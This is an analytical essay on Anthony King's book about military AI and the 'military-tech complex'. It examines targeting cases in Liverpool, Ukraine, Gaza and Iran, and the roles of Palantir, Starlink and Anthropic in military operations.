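# Anthony King's "AI, Automation, and War": Military AI and the Military-Tech Complex

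## What the book argues and what evidence it uses

*AI, Automation, and War: The Rise of a Military-Tech Complex* is a book about how armed forces use artificial intelligence. Princeton University Press published it in August 2025. Its author, Anthony King, is professor of war studies at the University of Exeter. King argues that AI is not about to automate war, and that people still command and fight. On his account, armed forces have spent the past decade using AI to process more data than any human staff could, and to do it faster, chiefly to understand the battlefield better.

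King started out as a sociologist. When he became a lecturer at Exeter in 1997, his main interests were football hooliganism and social theory, according to the University of Exeter, and he began studying armies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2008 he contributed to Britain's new counter-insurgency doctrine. In late 2009 he worked at NATO's headquarters for southern Afghanistan, in Kandahar, in a small cell that gave the British general in command non-military and critical advice. From 2011 he advised successive brigades on their way to Helmand province, and about 1,400 officers attended his teaching on a single staff-college course. The university's *Understanding and Influencing Military Transformation and Operations*, the source of these details, was written to show the practical value of his research, so it presents his work favourably. In articles of 2010 and 2011, King also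 suggested that the British military's own ethos might have undermined its performance in Iraq and Afghanistan.

At the book's launch at the National Army Museum, King argued that AI has already changed some military operations but will not automate war. According to the University of Exeter's account of the launch, he named planning, cyber operations and, perhaps most important, targeting. These uses require data systems and algorithms that armed forces cannot build alone, so civilian technicians have moved into operational headquarters, where they work for commanders alongside military staff. King calls the resulting alliance of armed forces, defence ministries and technology companies a military-tech complex, after the military-industrial complex of the Cold War. The older arms makers handed over a finished tank or aircraft, but software suppliers stay involved because their products need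 constant revision during the fighting.

King also rejects human-machine teaming, a popular middle position that treats AI as a teammate working beside soldiers. He regards AI as a tool, and the team as the officers and civilian technicians who use and maintain it, which he calls military-tech teaming. The book ends with the paradox that AI makes single strikes quicker but, King expects, will make campaigns slower, because forces that can see and hit almost anything that moves leave each other little room to move.

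### Terms

Course notes on *AI, Automation, and War* paraphrase King's working definition of AI as computer programs that handle data independently enough to produce useful results that nobody programmed in. The definition depends on what a program does, so King doesn't have to decide whether it thinks. It covers both an image classifier that picks out trucks in drone footage and the language model behind a chatbot. Most of his argument concerns what he calls second-generation AI, systems that learn statistical patterns from very large datasets. The first generation followed logical rules that people had written by hand.

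Targeting means finding, identifying and ranking things to strike, and matching weapons to them. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. For example, a satellite image or a radio intercept might reveal a howitzer hidden in a wood. An analyst confirms that it is a gun and pinpoints its position, then staff officers weigh it against other targets and choose a weapon. A commander approves the strike, a battery fires, and a drone checks the damage.

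A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses information and suggests options, while a person decides. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the commander does not approve each target. Neither idea is new. In *Digital Targeting* (2024), a journal article that covers some of the same ground as the book, King lists automated weapons that armed forces have used for years, including the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile, which both shoot down incoming threats.

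The line between support and autonomy may be less clear than the definitions make it look. At the launch, the panellist Simona Soare drew on her experiments and simulations with armed forces to suggest that AI might soon filter data so thoroughly that it frames, and perhaps even determines, what a commander thinks. A person would still give the order, so King's description would hold formally, but the software would already have determined much of the decision by filtering what the commander saw.

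### The two predictions King opposes

King argues against two groups of writers. The first expects AI to take over strategy, which means deciding whether, when and how to fight. His leading example is *The Age of AI*, a 2021 book by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They reason that if AI gives any military advantage, states will adopt it, if only to defend themselves against states that have. They also warn that AI acts faster than people can follow, and that its reasons for acting may not resemble human ones. If it controlled weapons, including nuclear weapons, the habits of deterrence that have held since 1945 could collapse. They want governments to prevent this by ensuring that humans make the essential decisions.

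Kenneth Payne, a British military scholar, reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. Fear, pity and hatred have always shaped what commanders do. A machine has none of these emotions, so Payne concludes that handing decisions to AI would change the nature of war. James Johnson, another scholar of military AI, doubts that machines can do a commander's job but thinks they may end up with it anyway because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a crisis, with too much data and too little time, officers would defer to the software because they didn't know what else to do. Johnson's argument is harder for King to answer because evidence that AI lacks judgement doesn't refute it.

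The second group expects AI to take over weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has worked on AI since the 1980s, said in the BBC's Reith Lectures that an ordinary shipping container could hold a million small lethal drones, and that such weapons would become "cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction". In July 2015 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and many AI researchers signed an open letter expressing the same worry. They wrote that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, because these, unlike nuclear weapons, would be cheap and fairly easy to make.

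Either prediction could come true without the other, since generals might keep every strategic decision and still send out drones that choose their own targets. King nevertheless argues that both rest on the same mistake. He says their proponents take a few striking demonstrations, assume the future these seem to point to, and then interpret the present in light of that future. In *Robot Wars* (2024) he added specific objections to the forecasts about drone swarms, for instance that they leave out how much swarms depend on other weapons.

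King examines how armed forces have used AI over the last two decades and how they have reorganised themselves to do it. He studies the past because, he concludes, there is no evidence about the future. He cites David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who argued that no number of past collisions between billiard balls logically guarantees how the next pair will behave. King keeps his own tentative predictions for the end of the book and tries not to look more than about ten years ahead.

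Hume's point also applies to King, whose claim that "AI will not automate war" is a forecast. The record of recent wars can show that claims about robot armies were exaggerated, but it can't show that they will remain so. King partly concedes this when he calls the book provisional and allows that events may overtake it.

### What the strategy documents show

King first draws on what governments have published about their plans. His main American source is the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Schmidt led with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. The commissioners gave priority to intelligence work and wrote that perhaps no other national security function was better suited to AI. Machines would sift data from every source, translate, spot connections and alert analysts. The commissioners wanted the separate branches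 of intelligence to feed one continuous stream of analysis. In war, they expected many uses of AI to "complement, rather than supplant the role of humans".

The British papers are similar. In its 2021 *Data Strategy for Defence*, the Ministry of Defence called data an "enduring strategic asset" and complained that its own data sat in contractual, technical and behavioural silos. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, described a scenario in which sensors on satellites or drones detect a distant ambush and warn a soldier, AI works out the best response, and the soldier chooses between an air strike, a drone swarm attack and a cyber attack. This is almost exactly decision support, though one of the options, the drone swarm, is the weapon that King thinks scholars worry about too much.

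King has less evidence from NATO. The public summary of its AI strategy, from October 2021, sets out six principles of responsible use, such as lawfulness and reliability, and calls for a secure data infrastructure, but does not mention targeting. King makes a reasonable guess that targeting will be a major use, based on the alliance's emphasis on responsibility.

In the book, King adds other American papers, including the National Defense Strategy of 2018 and an army field manual, and finds the same order of priorities. Together, the documents support the limited claim that when these governments explained in public what they wanted from military AI, they talked mostly about data, intelligence and faster decisions. Scholars who wrote as if drone swarms were the whole programme had misjudged that emphasis.

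The commission's two leaders, however, saw no conflict between wanting better intelligence now and robot fighters later. Schmidt has written that autonomous drones will eventually replace soldiers and crewed artillery altogether. Work once said it would be shameful if, ten years on, the first one through a breach in an enemy's defences wasn't a robot. The Third Offset, the policy the United States began in 2014 to keep its military lead over China and Russia, covered autonomy and robotics as well as AI. Spending would be better evidence of intentions than statements, but the figure King gives, $1.8 billion for AI in the Pentagon's 2024 budget, doesn't separate intelligence software from weapons.

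Strategy papers can prove very little about practice. Officials write them for legislatures, allies and suppliers as well as for their own staff, and a ministry with plans for autonomous weapons has good reason not to open a public document with them. King warns that there is "always a major gap between policy and practice". A ministry may promise a single pool of data but never get its departments to share, or a unit at war may start using more autonomous drones before anyone has written a policy on them. Strategy papers also go out of date. In June 2025, two months before the book came out, King published an article in *The Conversation* titled *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare*, which suggests that British plans had by then moved some way from the data strategy of 2021.

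### The interviews and their limits

To get from policy to practice, King talked to people from armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies in the United States, Britain and Israel. Sources differ slightly on how many. Jacobin's review of the book, *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), gives 123. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in an endorsement on the publisher's page, and Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University, in a short review, both give 126. That is the better figure because, according to the course notes, it comes from King's own acknowledgements.

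King says he chose the United States and Israel because they are pioneers in the military use of AI, and Britain because it represents medium-sized NATO members trying to keep up. He also expected Western or westernised forces to give him access more readily than Russia's or China's.

King's interviews vary a good deal in their value as evidence, as *Digital Targeting* shows. For a British Army operation in 2020, he spoke in June and July 2022 to the brigadier in command, an officer from the brigade's mapping cell and the civilian professor who had led the design of the data system. He names all three, and readers can check their accounts of the same few weeks against one another. For the American side, he relies at one point on a US Air Force lieutenant general, whom he identifies only by rank and who told him what another general had said to senior colleagues. This second-hand account may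 well be accurate, but readers cannot check it.

A larger problem is that many of the informants work inside the system they describe. An officer who brought software into a headquarters has a stake in its success, as does the company that sold it. Both also have professional and legal reasons to insist that humans make the decisions, which is the claim King most needs to establish. His long service as an adviser and teacher presumably gave him access, and it helps him tell a working headquarters from a sales pitch, but it also makes him close to the profession whose accounts he relies on. Insiders are strong witnesses to how a headquarters changed its staffing, but their accounts of how carefully officers check a machine's suggestions need support from records or outsiders.

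Many of those records are secret. Much of what the United States did to help Ukraine find targets remains classified, so King reconstructs it from public sources, including a *Washington Post* article by David Ignatius that he describes as "careful and oblique". He hedges accordingly, writing that things "seem" to have happened or that it is "possible" they did.

The biggest gap in the book's evidence is on China. King quotes China's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and mentions displays such as a formation of a thousand drones at a 2017 air show, but he relies largely on published plans and other scholars' work, and has no interviews from inside the Chinese armed forces. He says that his evidence is not comprehensive. His finding that armed forces use AI mainly to process data therefore strictly applies only to three friendly states that share technology and suppliers. It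 leaves open whether Chinese commanders have made the same choice, which is what American planners who fear a race with China would most want to know.

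## How armies have used AI to find targets: Liverpool, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

King thinks AI has proved its military value most clearly in targeting. His evidence comes from an American programme for analysing drone video, a British Army operation against Covid in Liverpool, Israel's bombing of Gaza and a strike on a Russian headquarters in Ukraine. The American attack on Iran in 2026 came after the book, so it tests his argument against a case he did not choose.

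### Liverpool, 2020

On 6 November 2020 Liverpool began offering rapid Covid tests to people without symptoms who lived or worked in the city, to find carriers who didn't know they were infectious. About 2,000 soldiers under 8 Engineer Brigade set up and ran the test sites. The first six went into council buildings because officials could approve those quickly, according to the University of Liverpool's *Liverpool Covid-SMART Community Testing Pilot* (2021). An officer in the brigade's two-person mapping cell told King they had put the early sites "in random spots".

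The cell then looked for better data. Local health bodies had already linked the records of 2.7 million people in the region, and the brigade could see the totals but not individual patients' records. It added population density and measurements of the virus in waste water, which showed where infected people were, including those who hadn't been tested. The waste-water data had gaps and left out the district of Everton entirely. The cell also drew a "neglect map" showing where the most people had gone longest without a test site within a fifteen-minute walk. The early sites had favoured "the worried well and the affluent", while infections clustered in poor, crowded districts where few people had cars and many couldn't afford to isolate.

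The brigade calculated that a mobile site had to be within 800 metres of people's homes, and found that straight-line distances on a map understated how far people had to walk. If a site is 600 metres east and 500 metres north of a block of flats, the straight-line distance is √(600² + 500²), or 781 metres, which is within the limit, but someone following a grid of streets walks 600 + 500 = 1,100 metres. On a perfect grid, the addresses within an 800-metre walk fill a diamond of 1.28 square kilometres, while a circle with an 800-metre radius covers 2.01. If people lived evenly across that circle, more than a third of them would have to walk further than 800 metres. The cell therefore used street distance, which mathematicians call Manhattan distance, in its maps.

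The software only measured distances and displayed patterns. Analysts from the army, the council and the university helped to choose sites, and the health department approved them. On 20 November the organisers kept 15 popular sites and moved other resources to smaller ones where few people were coming forward. Officers also asked local leaders to bring people in, much as they had once courted elders in Afghanistan.

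King concedes that the brigade did not routinely use machine learning. His own working definition of AI requires useful results that nobody programmed in, and a formula for street distance doesn't meet it because it does exactly what its programmer wrote. Liverpool is therefore an example of planning with data that only loosely counts as AI.

His article also gives two incompatible sets of results. In one passage, infection rates fell "to around a fifth" and hospital admissions to around a quarter, which would mean reductions of about 80 and 75 per cent. In another, cases fell by 20 per cent and admissions by 43 per cent. The second version is much closer to the published evaluation. *Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions* (Zhang, Barr and colleagues, 2022) compared Liverpool with a weighted mix of English neighbourhoods that matched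 it on earlier admissions, poverty and other characteristics. During the month of army support, Liverpool had 43 per cent fewer admissions than the comparison group, or about 146 fewer. Over the whole period to 2 January, it had 25 per cent fewer. King's first passage seems to misreport this 25 per cent reduction as a fall to a quarter.

Even the correct figures are uncertain. The University of Liverpool's earlier report estimated the reduction in admissions at 16 per cent, with a range that included no effect. It used a different method and followed the city until April 2021. Angela Raffle, a public health consultant, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to full report on the Liverpool COVID-SMART Community Testing pilot* (2021) that no control areas had been chosen in advance. Iain Buchan, who led the design of the health data system, also co-wrote the 2022 evaluation.

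A bigger problem for King's purposes is that these studies estimate the effect of mass testing as a whole, including the publicity around it, and don't separate out the effect of choosing sites with data. *Evaluating social and spatial inequalities* (Green, García-Fiñana and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring that effect. It found that each extra kilometre to the nearest site was associated with 11 per cent fewer tests, so placement probably mattered. But the gap in testing between more and less deprived areas stayed wide, even though the brigade had identified it. By the end of January, only 32 per cent of people in the most deprived fifth of the city's areas had taken a test, compared with 53 per cent in the least deprived fifth.

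Brigadier Joe Fossey, who commanded the brigade, told King that he had at first thought about finding the virus as he would have thought about finding the Taliban. But King admits that extrapolating directly from Liverpool to combat would be "an evidential leap". A virus doesn't smash sensors or plant false readings, and a badly placed test site mostly wastes time and money. The staff work is more comparable to that of a war. The health service did not at first want to share data with the army, and the Ministry of Defence had to change its own permissions. King credits the close relationship between Fossey and Buchan with getting past both obstacles. This is decent evidence for his idea of military-tech teaming, but it doesn't show whether AI picks military targets well.

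### Ukraine, 2022

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with machine learning, because American drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. To train an image classifier, people mark the trucks, buildings or weapons in many pictures, and the program adjusts itself until it can find similar shapes in new ones. It then flags likely objects in new footage for an analyst to check. Google worked on the project until its employees protested, and Maven later expanded to other kinds of data.

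According to King, two generals brought the approach to the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Erik Kurilla, who commanded the corps from 2019 to 2022, had used some of Maven's methods with special forces in Afghanistan. His successor, Christopher Donahue, set up a data cell of soldiers and civilians and hired Jared Summers, a former technology chief at Exxon, as the corps's chief technology officer. King says Kurilla had already given a similar job to another civilian, but also quotes Donahue calling Summers "our first". After Russia's invasion in February 2022, the corps sent a forward headquarters to Wiesbaden, Germany, to help the Ukrainians.

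In King's reconstruction, software from the American company Palantir combined data that included satellite images, intercepted phone and radio messages, and pictures that soldiers and civilians had posted online. Combining sources, which armed forces call fusion, matters because each source is weak alone. For instance, a radio intercept might place a headquarters somewhere in a village, a satellite image might show four buildings there with vehicles outside, and a soldier's photograph might show which one has the aerials. King thinks the Ukrainian strike on a barracks full of Russian recruits on 31 December 2022 began with pictures that Russian soldiers had put on social media, which American monitoring software seems to have picked up.

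The New York Times investigation *The Secret History of the War in Ukraine* (2025) has since confirmed much of the general picture. American and Ukrainian officers planned operations together in Wiesbaden, and the Americans passed precise targeting information to soldiers in the field. The investigation reports that the Ukrainians received little more than lists of coordinates on a secure cloud, sorted by priority. When Ukrainian officers asked why they should trust the lists, Donahue would say "Don't worry about how we found out" and invite them to complain if they didn't like the results.

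People therefore made decisions at both ends. Americans judged what was worth hitting and how urgent it was, while Ukrainians judged whether to use ammunition on it and risk giving away a gun's position. The Ukrainians could find out afterwards whether they had hit something useful, but before firing they had to trust the identification, much as an officer has to trust software he can't inspect.

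King's most dramatic example, a Ukrainian strike on a Russian headquarters near Izyum on 1 May 2022, is also his weakest. The strike came during a visit by Valery Gerasimov, Russia's most senior general. In his article, King writes that Gerasimov received a minor shrapnel wound and that XVIII Airborne Corps possibly helped to locate him "with complete precision". Ukrainian officials gave conflicting accounts at the time of whether he was still there when the strike landed. In the book, King says soldiers ran the operation that found Gerasimov, while civilians in their headquarters adjusted the software and fixed problems as they arose.

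Reporting on what Washington shared suggests the opposite. Business Insider's *US officials tried to stop Ukraine from killing high-ranking Russian general* summarises a New York Times investigation of December 2022, which found that American officials had learned of Gerasimov's travel plans but withheld them from Ukraine, fearing that his death could lead to a war between the United States and Russia. According to Euromaidan Press' *US warned Ukraine against killing Russian top general Gerasimov*, the Ukrainians found out anyway, and American officials checked with the White House and asked them not to attack. By then Ukraine had already launched the strike. The 2025 investigation added that the White House had banned sharing intelligence on the whereabouts of Russia's most senior leaders, such as Gerasimov.

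A weaker form of King's inference could still be true. The December report gave no date for the attack, as TASS's *Kiev tried to kill Chief of Russia’s General Staff Gerasimov* (2022) noted, so it may not be the attack King describes, though it probably is. The Americans might also have supplied the position of the headquarters as an ordinary target, without mentioning the general's visit. In that case, AI would have helped to find the headquarters, but Ukraine's own intelligence would have discovered that the general was there.

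King is wrong to suggest that the weapon was "probably" an American HIMARS rocket launcher. The United States did not announce that it would send HIMARS until a month after the strike, and the first launchers reached Ukraine on 23 June. Ukraine did have its own Soviet-designed rocket artillery.

The broader claim that a headquarters with civilian technicians and good software helped Ukraine hit Russian forces doesn't depend on this one strike. The 2025 investigation describes a better example, a rocket attack in mid-2022 on the headquarters of Russia's 58th Army in the Kherson region, for which the Americans did provide targeting information. Even there, outsiders can't easily tell how much the AI contributed and how much American satellites and eavesdropping did, since that intelligence would have been valuable with much simpler software.

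### Gaza, from 2023

Israel was already using AI to generate targets before the war that began in October 2023. King quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the armed forces, who said that in the fighting of May 2021 a new system could produce 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously found 50 to 100 a year. Yossi Sariel, a former commander of the signals intelligence agency Unit 8200, claimed that a team of people and software could give the army 80,000 targets before a war and another 1,500 each day during it.

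These systems did not help on 7 October 2023, when Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Hamas knocked out cameras and sensors along the border, so the software had no fresh data. King notes that Egypt had also warned Israel days before the attack.

In the bombing that followed, the army used two systems that journalists have described. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender identifies people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an article in +972 Magazine, called *Lavender*, based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the program used surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents to score how likely each person was to be a militant. It had been trained on data about known militants to look for features such as frequent changes of phone or membership of a chat group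 with a known fighter. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

The officers said that a check of a sample had found the list about 90 per cent accurate, and that the army then let them treat it almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The errors included people who shared a name with a fighter or had acquired a fighter's old phone. Abraham also reported that the army had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

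If the reported error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake, although the army did not attack everyone on it. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days.

The Israeli army disputed this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, that the army did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources call for some caution because they were anonymous, but they had first-hand experience and their accounts agreed with one another. Parts of both accounts could be true, since the army mostly described what its rules required and the officers described what they did.

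Gospel and Lavender count as decision support because a person approved the strikes. But to judge a target, that person needs evidence besides the machine's answer and enough time to consider it. An officer who only spends 20 seconds checking that the target is male approves the strike without really judging whether he is a fighter. The check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake, which is a much more likely error on a list of supposed fighters.

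Automation bias, which worries James Johnson, may explain part of this. Psychologists also use the term when people overlook something because the machine did not flag it. The problem is much older than Lavender. Jon Lindsay (2026) of Georgia Tech, a former US Navy intelligence officer, points to Igloo White, a Vietnam War system that collected sensor data in a central computer to direct American air strikes on supply lines. The Vietnamese often fooled it with decoys.

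The 20-second checks seem to have had more to do with policy than with automation bias. Commanders wanted a great many targets and tolerated cursory checks to get them. Lindsay thinks Israel's lax rules of engagement probably contributed more to the civilian death toll than automation bias did. This partly supports King, because it makes people responsible, but the people who exercised judgement were higher in the chain of command than the officers checking the targets. Someone had to choose the score above which Lavender treated a person as a militant, and a lower threshold produces a longer list with more civilians on it. That one choice affected thousands of people and left the officer at the screen with little to decide. King's account of human command therefore describes the campaign as a whole much better than it describes individual strikes.

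### Iran, 2026

Almost all of King's examples predate generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The US military has since used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in its operations in Venezuela and Iran, together with Maven, by then a widely used Palantir system. Lindsay says Maven's algorithms picked out possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence, while Claude helped planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities. He cites a *Washington Post* report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran.

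That works out at one target every 86 seconds, but it isn't comparable with the 20 seconds in Gaza. Many officers work at the same time, and planners can prepare targets long before a war starts, so the rate of strikes doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking each one. It also doesn't measure whether the targets were worth hitting. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (2025), Barrett-Taylor and Wilde compare this sort of efficiency to a Swiss watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is three hours slow.

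Lindsay's reading of the campaign is close to King's. He argues that AI improves prediction, meaning the production of new data from existing data, but people still have to decide what to predict and what to do about it, so more AI makes people more important. This division of work suits Maven's original job, because whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher is a question of fact. Ranking targets is harder to divide, because putting a radar station above an ammunition store means judging how much each matters to the campaign and how many civilians would die in each strike. If a language model drafts the ranking, the draft already includes that judgment, and a busy planner may not reconsider it.

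In the worst reported error of the campaign's opening days, a strike on a girls' school next to an Iranian naval base killed about 175 people, most of them pupils. According to a March 2026 Georgia Tech article, the evidence pointed to an American Tomahawk cruise missile, and an intelligence failure could have been the cause. This doesn't establish what part, if any, the software played. An image classifier might have mistaken the school for part of the base, or an old database might have listed the building as military, a mistake that a careful analyst with a recent photograph could have caught. To distinguish between these possibilities, investigators would need to know what the software showed, who looked at it and how long they had.

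## Technology companies inside military operations: Palantir, Starlink and Anthropic

American officers used Palantir's software to find Russian targets in 2022 and Iranian ones in 2026. In both campaigns they relied on Palantir, which kept changing the software after selling it. Arrangements like these make up what King calls the military-tech complex, in which companies supply data, software, computing and staff for operations already under way.

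### How it differs from the Cold War complex

President Dwight Eisenhower made the phrase "military-industrial complex" famous in January 1961, when he warned that a permanent arms industry and a large military might gain "unwarranted influence" over government. A company that built bombers wanted the government to buy more, and so did the towns where it employed people. But once the air force had the bombers, the manufacturer had no say in where they flew.

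King thinks software changes this relationship because it needs upkeep. A program that recognises tanks in drone video, for instance, may miss tanks that the enemy has fitted with metal cages, so engineers have to collect new pictures and retrain it. The seller of a service such as satellite internet also runs it from day to day and can restrict it. Some engineers now work in the headquarters that use their software, whereas Cold War arms workers mostly stayed in factories and design offices.

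This contrast is too simple, because other military systems have also relied on private organisations after delivery. In the late 1950s the US Air Force began running its SAGE air-defence network on IBM computers, and a private organisation, the System Development Corporation, wrote the programs and kept programmers at the sites. Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter still depends on the company for software and technical data years after delivery. The technology industry isn't new to defence either, since military contracts helped to start the digital revolution, according to the abstract of Lawrence Freedman's review of the book in *Foreign Affairs* (2026).

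Freedman, a historian of strategy, also sees a larger change in the worldwide commercial interests of companies such as Microsoft and Palantir, which complicate their relations with the armed forces. Microsoft could survive without the Pentagon, whereas Lockheed Martin hardly could, and it has foreign customers who may dislike its military work. It therefore has more freedom and more reason to refuse a contract.

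A review in the journal *Hikama* (2025) describes the military-tech complex as rivalling the older military-industrial complex in influence. Its government contracts are still much smaller. In the summer of 2025 the US Army announced it was combining 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. That averages at most $1 billion a year, and the Army has not committed to spending the full amount. Lockheed Martin earns tens of billions of dollars from the US government every year. If the technology companies have comparable influence, it comes from their role in military operations.

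### How Palantir got in

Palantir's founders took their idea from PayPal, where a program called Igor helped investigators spot fraud by connecting suspicious payments. Intelligence officers in Iraq and Afghanistan also needed to connect scattered information. A phone number, a car and a bomb fragment might all lead to the same person, but the records were often in separate databases.

Special forces adopted Palantir's software early. They had their own money and more freedom to spend it than ordinary units, and the software was built to find connections, which helped them hunt insurgent networks. In King's account, they then promoted it to the rest of the military. Some regular commanders also wanted it, including Colonel Harry Tunnell, who led a brigade in southern Afghanistan. In July 2010 Michael Flynn, then the senior American intelligence officer in the country, sent the Pentagon an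 urgent request for software of this kind. The army was building its own intelligence system and turned down several units' requests for Palantir's.

Palantir sued the army in 2016, arguing that it had ignored a 1994 law requiring agencies to consider existing commercial products before paying for new ones. The court agreed, and in 2019 the army chose Palantir to supply part of the system it had tried to build without the company. King emphasises the trust between elite units and Palantir's engineers, which explains why the software had support inside the military, but the company also needed the court ruling to win business from the regular army.

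### New ways of buying, and Google's withdrawal

The Pentagon traditionally buys weapons by writing a full specification, then spending years on design, testing and production. This can work for a ship, but a software specification is often out of date before the first user sees the product. In 2015 the Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, which describes a problem, invites companies to propose solutions and pays for a prototype. If the prototype works, the military can order more without holding a new competition. In 2018 the Pentagon added the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, led by Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Project Maven, to spread AI through the services.

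King treats both bodies as bridges between military users and commercial engineers, but they didn't remove the old obstacles. In 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 before the system was in use.

Employees could also be an obstacle. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter objecting to Maven, and that June the company said it would not renew its contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's policy for several years, but Maven continued with other suppliers, including Palantir. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and signed a new Pentagon contract five months later.

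Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed similar contracts that July. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Each deal was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes, with uses from logistics to "warfighting". All four contracts provided for the company and the military to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data, told Biddle that the terms had engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. The contracts are good evidence for King's claim that the companies do more than deliver a product, because they don't rely on interviews with people who have a stake in the story. But many pages are heavily redacted, and a contract can't show how much an engineer affected any particular operation.

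### Officers and technicians as the team

King rejects the phrase "human-machine teaming" because software lacks the aims and responsibilities of a teammate. He borrows Karl Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, in which people credit an object with powers that come from the labour behind it. One of his examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A team of DeepMind engineers had designed and trained the program, but most people remember the match as a contest between a man and a machine.

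King's alternative to "human-machine teaming" is "military-tech teaming", which includes the civilian technicians. At the XVIII Airborne Corps, his main case, Palantir's contractors worked close to the users. If the software confused two kinds of vehicle, an officer could tell an engineer who was able to fix it. The phrase "human-machine teaming" leaves out this work and so obscures the question of whom to train, pay and hold responsible.

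Calling AI a tool also has a drawback, because newer systems do more without instruction than an image classifier does. A language model with access to other programs can carry out a series of tasks that nobody has specified one by one. Although it isn't a colleague, an officer has to supervise it, and doing so is closer to overseeing a junior member of staff than to using a map. King is right about where responsibility lies, but the word "tool" is less useful for describing how such systems behave.

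The arrangement also exposes the technicians to legal risk. Under the laws of war, an enemy may not attack civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only while they do so. 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross counts passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces as direct participation, but generally not designing or manufacturing weapons. An engineer who improves an image classifier in California therefore keeps her protection from attack, but she may lose it if she sits in a headquarters and adjusts the software to find a particular command post before a strike. She also lacks a soldier's legal right to fight, so a state that captured her could prosecute her for acts that would be lawful for a soldier.

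Jacobin's reviewer goes further than King on the problem of responsibility, arguing that corporate software is reshaping combat judgment while armed forces keep just enough "human control" on paper to deflect blame. After a mistaken strike, the engineer can say that an officer approved it, and the officer can say that the software put the target on the list. This doesn't legally excuse a commander who orders an unlawful attack, but it makes a case harder to prove because investigators must establish what the commander could have known about the software's errors. The reviewer's claim that the arrangement serves to deflect blame needs evidence of motive, because responsibility could become blurred without anyone intending it.

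### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's government asked Musk for it in February 2022, within days of the Russian invasion, and Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to communicate and to direct drones and artillery. King calls this a partial privatisation of strategy, because a company could now affect what an army could do.

The best-known example concerns a 2022 Ukrainian sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson's September 2023 biography of Musk said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to turn off. He said Ukraine had asked SpaceX to activate the service as far as Sevastopol and he had refused, because the company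 would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk has also said American sanctions barred SpaceX from offering the service in Crimea without government approval.

In the corrected, less dramatic story, a private businessman refused to extend a service rather than cutting it off during an attack. This still supports King's argument, because Ukraine needed his agreement to carry out an operation against an invader.

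In July 2025 Reuters published a report closer to the original accusation. Citing three people familiar with the order, it said Musk had told an engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. Reuters said troops lost contact with drones and an attempt to surround the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. Because the account rests on anonymous sources, it is weaker evidence than the Crimean refusal, which Musk confirmed. SpaceX acknowledged another restriction in February 2023, when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

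SpaceX had this power because it ran the satellites and Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to. The Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service under a contract it confirmed in June 2023. A contract gives a government more influence over a supplier than a favour does, but it doesn't give the government control of the service.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon reached a crisis in February 2026, six months after King's book appeared. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Their terms of use already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions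 but kept those two. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

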